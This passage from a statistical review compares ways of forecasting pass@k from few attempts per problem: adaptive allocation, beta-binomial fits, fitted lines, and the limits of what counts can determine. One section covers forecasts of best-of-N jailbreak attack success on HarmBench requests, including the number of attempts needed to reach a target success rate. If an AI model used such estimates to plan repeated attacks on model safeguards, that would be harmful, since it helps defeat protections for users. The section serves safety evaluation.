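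While any problem remains unsolved, this rule stops sampling each problem after its first success and cycles through the unsolved ones. On the invented benchmark of 127 problems, dividing 10,000 attempts equally gives each problem 79, while the adaptive rule gives about 220 to each problem still unsolved at the end. A forecast for k = 1,000 then extrapolates to 4.5 times the largest number of attempts made on any problem, instead of 13 times.

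The gain is smaller when most problems are hard. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each. Dividing a total of 10,000 attempts equally among all 140 problems gives each one 71. The adaptive rule could give the 87 unsolved problems at most 115 each, even if the others needed none.

Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily isolate the benefit of adaptive allocation on their real data. In simulations, it roughly matched or beat equal allocation on every difficulty distribution they tried. It helped most when a few problems were far harder than the rest, for example one with p = 0.0001 among others between 0.1 and 0.3. It also greatly reduced the error when half the problems were impossible, because many failed attempts on the same problem are evidence that it is impossible rather than just hard.

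They support the rule with a theorem about a simpler forecast, which puts each problem's observed success rate into the pass@k formula. For large numbers of attempts, the variance of that forecast is lowest when the attempts on problem i are proportional to

√(p_i · (1 − p_i)^(2k−1)).

This quantity is largest at p_i = 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 for k = 1,000. A problem with a thousandth of that success probability should get only about a nineteenth as many attempts, and an impossible problem should get none. The adaptive rule gives all unsolved problems the same number of attempts, however hard they are. So the theorem supports giving few attempts to easy problems, but not giving many to the hardest ones. The theorem also covers only variance, and the simpler forecast has a large bias when k is far above the number of attempts.

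Stopping at a success doesn't invalidate the beta-binomial fit. The decision to stop depends only on results already observed, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β, and the same α and β maximise it.

Kazdan and colleagues say that regression can't readily use adaptive data because it needs the same number of attempts on every problem. The standard estimate of pass@k does have this requirement, but the share of problems solved within their first k attempts also estimates pass@k. In the example above, it would do so up to about k = 220, so regression could have used the same attempts with a later fitting window.

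### Attack success from 100 to 1,000 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, gave every request the same number of attempts in their main test. They repeated 159 harmful requests from HarmBench with random variation, across twelve combinations of three variation methods, two models and two automatic graders. They forecast ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request.

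They fit a beta-binomial model to the success counts but use only its α. Their forecast for N attempts is

1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

This is a power law for F(k) that starts from the measured failure rate at k = n and takes its exponent from the difficulty distribution rather than from a fitted line. Starting from a measured point limits the forecast error if the Beta distribution fits poorly.

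The method's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline. (The introduction gives 1.25 for the method, and the discussion of another chart gives 1.8 against 9.4.) However, the baseline is very weak. It puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for 1,000 attempts, so a request with one success in 100 gets a 99.996% chance and a request with none gets zero. This makes the forecast practically the same as ASR@100, so its 12-point error is roughly the rise in success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

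Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%, which left 11.4% of the requests unanswered rather than the predicted 17.5%. The forecast formula would be almost exact if difficulty followed the fitted Beta distribution, so these sets probably contained fewer very hard requests than the fits implied. The twelve combinations share the same requests, though, so they are not independent evidence.

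Feng and colleagues also fitted the formula of Hughes and colleagues to the observed curves. They report that their own forecast was more accurate, both when extrapolating from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000. This comparison is fairer than the one by Kazdan and colleagues because the regression uses the negative log pass rate and every request gets the same number of attempts. If the fit included the early part of the curve, starting it later might have narrowed the gap.

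The published rates allow a rough check of this for GPT-4.1-mini, because Feng and colleagues also report the measured ASR@200. In the table, the letters stand for the three methods of variation and the numbers for the two graders. The ASR@100 column is the paper's baseline, averaged over five runs. The values in the last column come from extending a line for the negative log pass rate through k = 100 and k = 200.

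| Set | ASR@100 | ASR@200 | ASR@1,000 | Beta-based forecast from n = 100 | Line through k = 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 63.4% | 66.9% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| A2 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| B1 | 77.2% | 83.3% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| B2 | 67.0% | 76.3% | 88.6% | 82.5% | 89.7% |
| C1 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| C2 | 90.3% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 98.7% |

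The line has a mean error of 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the Beta-based forecast. But the line uses data up to k = 200 and takes its second point from the measured reference curve, so this doesn't show that regression is the better method. An evaluator with 200 attempts per request would measure that point with more noise. For set B1, lowering ASR@200 by 1.5 points would lower the line's forecast from 92.2% to 89.5%, making it about as inaccurate as the Beta-based one. The check suggests that these curves were nearly straight beyond k = 100, so noise would have been a larger problem than curvature for a line fitted at large k.

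The error of the Beta-based forecast fell slowly as the amount of data grew. At k = 1,000, the error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. The error was also larger when the number of attempts varied randomly between requests.

Feng and colleagues derive a confidence interval for their forecast, but it is too narrow because it includes only the uncertainty in α. They treat ASR@n as exact, although the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2.8 points at n = 100.

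An evaluator may instead want to know how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. Solving the forecast formula for N gives

N = n · ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target))^(1/α).

With 200 attempts per request and a target of 95%, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223, so none of these predictions reached far beyond the data. Longer ones depend heavily on α. If ASR@200 is 90%, reaching 95% takes 800 attempts with α = 0.5 but 6,400 with α = 0.2. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round, saying that a small α makes the required number of attempts modest.)

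### Forecasts for the problems actually tested

A fitted Beta distribution describes the kind of problem in a benchmark, but an evaluator often wants pass@k for the particular problems tested. An estimator can combine the fitted distribution with each problem's own results. After s successes in n attempts, the updated distribution for that problem is Beta(α + s, β + n − s), and the chance that k further attempts all fail is

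B(α + s, β + n − s + k) / B(α + s, β + n − s).

With a beta prior of α = β = 1 and no successes in ten attempts, the expected probability that k further attempts all fail is 11/(11 + k), or 9.9% for k = 100. Averaging this probability over the problems gives the failure rate for the benchmark.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues study estimators of this type on three coding benchmarks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (ICML 2026). They also use the fitted distribution to judge whether further sampling is likely to solve more problems, but caution that this measure depends on how well the distribution fits. They found that adding a separate share of impossible problems to the model was particularly informative in a setting where many success probabilities were close to zero. Feng and colleagues derive a similar extension, in which the attack success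 rate levels off below 100%.

Adding a separate share of problems with zero success probability fixes only one way a Beta distribution can fail. It doesn't describe a group of very hard but solvable problems, like the one in the earlier two-group benchmark.

### When a fitted line is accurate enough

Regression works best when the evaluator already has many attempts per problem and extends the curve by a factor of ten or less. Hughes and colleagues had a mean error of 4.6 points when they extended lines from 1,000 attempts to between 7,200 and 10,000, and errors were smaller in the check on GPT-4.1-mini, which extended the curve by a factor of five. These results are consistent with a warning by Kazdan and colleagues that power laws typically apply only at large k, so a small sampling budget can produce a poor fit. Even with many attempts, the evaluator should fit the line to the negative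 log pass rate or F(k), not to pass@k itself.

With about 100 attempts per problem, the evidence favours the difficulty distribution. For the type of random variation that Hughes and colleagues also used, Feng and colleagues had a mean error of 2.8 points over a 19-point rise from 100 to 1,000 attempts, or about 15% of the rise. Hughes and colleagues had ten times as many attempts to fit, but their lines for text requests had a mean error of 4.4 points on curves that typically rose by about 15 points, or about 30% of the rise. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and graders, and because shuffling distorted the curves of Hughes and colleagues.

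Only Kazdan and colleagues directly tested extensions by a factor of 100, and their regression used the wrong formula and a less favourable allocation of attempts. For extensions this large, none of these tests compares a line fitted to the late part of the negative log pass rate curve with a beta-binomial fit to the same attempts.

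## What a few attempts per problem can determine under any method

A better fitting method can't remove all the uncertainty from a long forecast, because the success counts lack some of the information the forecast needs. In a September 2026 preprint, Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per problem generally leave pass@k undetermined for every k above n, even with an unlimited number of problems. The same is true of the exponent and the constant in the left-tail theorem.

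### What the counts determine

If a problem has success probability p, the chance of s successes in n attempts is C(n, s)·p^s·(1 − p)^(n−s), which is a polynomial in p of degree n. With unlimited problems, an evaluator would know exactly what share have each number of successes from 0 to n. Each share is the average of the corresponding polynomial over the difficulty distribution.

There are n + 1 such polynomials, and every polynomial of degree n or less is a weighted sum of them. So the counts determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, which are the first n moments of the difficulty distribution. These moments in turn determine the counts, so the counts contain no other information about the distribution.

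F(k) is the average of (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k in p, so it depends on the first k moments of p. For example, F(2) is 1 minus twice the average of p, plus the average of p². The counts from n attempts per problem give all of these moments when k is at most n. With n = 100 and k = 1,000, they give only the first 100 of the 1,000 moments.

Testing more problems makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but only more attempts per problem can add another moment. Since all the p_i lie between 0 and 1, the first n moments limit the values of the missing ones, so the counts still confine F(k) to a range.

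Statisticians have known about this limit for decades. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) gives it as the reason many consider binomial mixtures unidentifiable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces the estimation problem to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to estimate the distribution of ability among people who had each taken a short test.

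*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that, with n attempts per problem, any estimation method has an average error above 1/(4n) for some difficulty distribution, however many problems the evaluator tests. The error is the average distance the estimated p values would have to move to match the true distribution. At n = 100 the bound is only 0.0025, but an error of that size matters a lot near p = 0. A problem with p = 0.0025 has an 8% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while one with p = 0 is certain to remain unsolved.

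### Identical counts from different distributions

Two benchmarks can give the same results with three attempts per problem but different failure rates with ten. In the first benchmark, the chance of success on each attempt, p, varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across problems. In the second, p is 0.211 for half the problems and 0.789 for the other half. With three attempts per problem, both benchmarks give 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes on a quarter of the problems each, on average. After ten attempts, the average share of problems with no success is 9.1% on the first benchmark and 4.7% on the second.

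Singh and Singh construct the same kind of pair for n = 64. They match the uniform distribution with a finite set of difficulties, chosen by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method for replacing an integral with a weighted sum. Thirty-three difficulties are enough. The hardest has p of about 0.0013 and makes up about 0.3% of the problems.

| k | F(k), uniform | F(k), 33 difficulties |
|---|---|---|
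| 64 | 0.0154 | 0.0154 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| 3,000 | 0.00033 | 0.00007 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000000008 |

The uniform curve is 1/(k + 1), which approaches a power law, while the other curve eventually declines exponentially. With 64 attempts per problem, no number of problems would be enough to distinguish the two. The forecasts hardly differ at k = 1,000 but differ by a factor of about 12,000 at k = 10,000.

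Fixing the exponent doesn't determine the forecast either. Singh and Singh add a rapid oscillation to the uniform density that leaves the counts at n = 64 and the limiting exponent unchanged but lowers the density at p = 0 from 1 to 0.2. Compared with the uniform density, the failure rate is about 1% lower at k = 1,000, about half as high at k = 10,000, and eventually a fifth as high. Another of their pairs of densities has identical counts but limiting exponents of 1 and 2.

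An evaluator who dismisses a density with dozens of oscillations as contrived is making an assumption about difficulty, which may be reasonable but can't be confirmed from the counts.

### Exceptions and the pooled-count assumption

The counts do determine the whole distribution when a benchmark has only r different difficulties and n is at least 2r. The product of the squared distances from p to each of those r values is a polynomial of degree 2r, so the counts determine its average, which is zero. Any other distribution with the same counts must also give zero, so it can only contain the same r values, and the counts then fix their shares. For example, with four attempts instead of three, the benchmark with p = 0.211 and p = 0.789 would no longer give the same counts as a uniform distribution.

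An evaluator who knew in advance that there were only r difficulties would need one fewer attempt. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 result by Blischke that 2r − 1 attempts are necessary and sufficient in that case. In practice, evaluators don't know the number of difficulties beforehand.

Singh and Singh's theorem also assumes that the problems are random draws from a larger population and that the evaluator uses only the pooled counts, meaning how many problems had each number of successes. On a fixed benchmark with labelled problems, the full distribution of the count on problem i would determine p_i, and therefore pass@k for any k. But n attempts on a problem yield only one count, and the evaluator could learn the distribution only by making many more attempts. Even those can't make up for tasks that don't represent the wider population,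 as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

The theorem as stated does not cover adaptive allocation, which gives hard problems more attempts, because n then varies between problems. The polynomial argument still applies if we replace n with the largest number of attempts any one problem can receive. Extra attempts on hard problems can therefore extend what the data determine, but a forecast far beyond that maximum still needs an assumption.

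### How wide the range is on real benchmarks

The identical-counts examples are artificial, so Singh and Singh also measured the ambiguity on public data from Brown and colleagues, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, CodeContests and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

They treated each problem's observed success rate over the 10,000 attempts as its true p_i. They used these values to calculate the counts that an unlimited supply of such problems would give at n = 16 and n = 64. Then they found the lowest and highest F(1,000) among all difficulty distributions that would give exactly those counts.

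| Benchmark and model | Reference F(1,000) | Range at n = 16 | Range at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 0.0673 | 0.0009 to 0.168 | 0.0663 to 0.0683 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.0314 | 0.00003 to 0.0755 | 0.0308 to 0.0319 |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.00214 | 0.00214 to 0.00476 | 0.00214 |
| CodeContests, 70B | 0.713 | 0.503 to 0.775 | 0.713 |

At n = 16, the counts for the 8B model on MATH are compatible with any pass@1,000 from 83% to 99.9%. For the 70B model on MATH, the highest compatible failure rate is about 2,600 times the lowest. At n = 64, the upper end of each MATH range is only 3% to 4% above the lower end, and the other two ranges are almost single points.

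The narrow ranges at n = 64 assume perfectly known counts, so they are less reassuring than they look. Singh and Singh needed very high numerical precision to compute them, and ordinary 16-digit arithmetic failed on all four data sets. This sensitivity may come partly from the algorithm. But on a real benchmark of 128 problems, a share near one third has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the range an evaluator could defend would be much wider.

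Singh and Singh offer one interval that allows for a limited number of problems. Suppose F(n) were known exactly. F(k) would be highest if every unsolved problem were impossible, which gives F(n), and lowest if all problems were equally hard, which gives F(n)^(k/n). If 30% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts, F(1,000) must lie between 0.000006 and 0.3. To allow for sampling error, they replace F(n) with the two ends of a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion. In simulations with n = 16, the typical interval for the 8B model on MATH ran from nearly zero to 0.417. The method is deliberately crude because it uses only the share of problems with no successes.

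The range also widens as the forecast extends to larger k. For the uniform distribution at n = 64, F(1,000) can lie between 0.00091 and 0.00111, while F(10,000) can lie between about 0.000000006 and 0.0009, with a true value of 0.0001.

The most ambiguous problems are those with p between about 1/k and 1/n, which the model rarely solves in n attempts but may well solve within k. A large share of such problems is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine the width of the range. On GSM8K, all the failure at k = 1,000 comes from one problem in this band, with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, yet the range at n = 64 is nearly a single value. Every other problem has a success rate above 0.2, so the hard one is easy to separate when the counts are known perfectly.

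Even the easy problems affect the width of the range. Singh and Singh built a synthetic benchmark with nine hard problems and varied only the other 119, keeping every p_i among them at 0.2 or above. At n = 16, the relative width varied by a factor of 28, although those 119 problems contribute almost nothing to failure at k = 1,000.

### How beta-binomial forecasts did on the same data

Singh and Singh then fitted a beta-binomial model to the calculated counts at n = 64. These counts have no sampling noise, so the errors come almost entirely from the assumption that difficulty follows a Beta distribution.

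This comparison uses a smoothed reference. A problem with c successes in 10,000 attempts gets a success probability of (c + 0.5)/10,001, so a problem the model never solved counts as very hard instead of impossible. The table gives the median of the resulting reference failure rate at k = 1,000.

| Benchmark and model | Reference failure | Forecast failure | Forecast ÷ reference | Squared error |
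|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 0.0656 | 0.0873 | 1.33 | 0.0005 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.0304 | 0.0434 | 1.43 | 0.0002 |
| CodeContests, 70B | 0.681 | 0.723 | 1.06 | 0.002 |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.0021 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.000004 |

The forecasts for MATH and CodeContests are too pessimistic, and all three lie above the 95% interval for the reference. The MATH forecasts are also well outside the ranges compatible with the counts at n = 64. Those ranges use unsmoothed success rates, but smoothing changes the MATH reference only slightly. The fitted Beta distributions therefore don't reproduce the counts exactly, though with only 128 problems the mismatch might be too small to notice.

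The CodeContests result depends on the smoothing. Counting the 87 never-solved problems as impossible gives a reference of 0.713, only 0.01 below the forecast of 0.723.

On GSM8K, the forecast understates failure by a factor of about 200. The 126 easier problems mostly determine the fit, and a Beta distribution that matches them places almost no problems near p = 0. The one hard problem has a 92% chance of no successes in 64 attempts, but it is too small a share of the benchmark to change the fit much. The reference value is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.0009 to 0.0038, but even the lower end is more than 85 times the forecast.

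This failure is hard to see in mean squared error, the score that Kazdan and colleagues use, because any forecast close to 1 scores well when the true pass rate is close to 1. GSM8K has the smallest squared error in the table, at about 4×10^(−6), although its forecast is by far the worst estimate of how many problems remain unsolved. CodeContests has the largest squared error and the smallest relative error. One of Kazdan and colleagues' error charts has a colour scale from roughly 0.001 to 0.1, on which the GSM8K error would look like zero.

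The score has the same weakness near a pass rate of 0, which may matter more to a safety evaluator. If the true attack success rate is 0.2% and the forecast is 0.001%, the squared error is again about 4×10^(−6). Comparing the logarithms of the forecast and true rates would show both errors.

### Forecasts that depend on a model

Even with these results, Singh and Singh think power laws and beta-binomial models can be useful if evaluators present their forecasts as conditional on the model. The evidence for such a forecast is how well the model predicts attempts left out of the fit. They recommend reporting direct estimates for k up to n separately from forecasts beyond n, and giving the range compatible with the counts alongside each forecast.

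In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) provide some evidence that a fitted distribution can improve forecasts slightly beyond the observed number of attempts. They fitted mixtures of one to four Beta distributions to results from 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per problem. For one target, the average of pass@1 through pass@60, the mixture fitted to ten attempts per problem had a mean error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for putting each observed success rate directly into the pass@k formula. That baseline is weak, and the forecast extends to only six times the number of attempts used. When the number of attempts per problem, n, was at least k, the standard estimate was more accurate than the mixture, and they recommend using the standard estimate in that case.

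A mixture of Beta distributions is more flexible than a single one, but the moment limit still applies. Five attempts per problem determine only five moments, while a two-component mixture has five parameters and a four-component mixture has eleven. When Tironi and colleagues fitted mixtures to a set of 3,600 science questions with five attempts per question, their selection rule chose a single component every time. Their confidence intervals assume that the chosen number of components is correct, so they do not account for the possibility that the model has the wrong shape.

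A fitted line has the same limit as a distribution-based forecast. The standard pass@k curve up to n contains the same information as the pooled counts, so a line fitted to it can use only the first n moments. Extending the line assumes that the higher moments keep the curve straight, while fitting a Beta distribution assumes that they follow from α and β. A poor fit to the counts is evidence against either assumption, but a good fit can't confirm what happens beyond n. Agreement between the two methods is also weak evidence that the forecasts are right, since both can miss the same small group of very hard problems.
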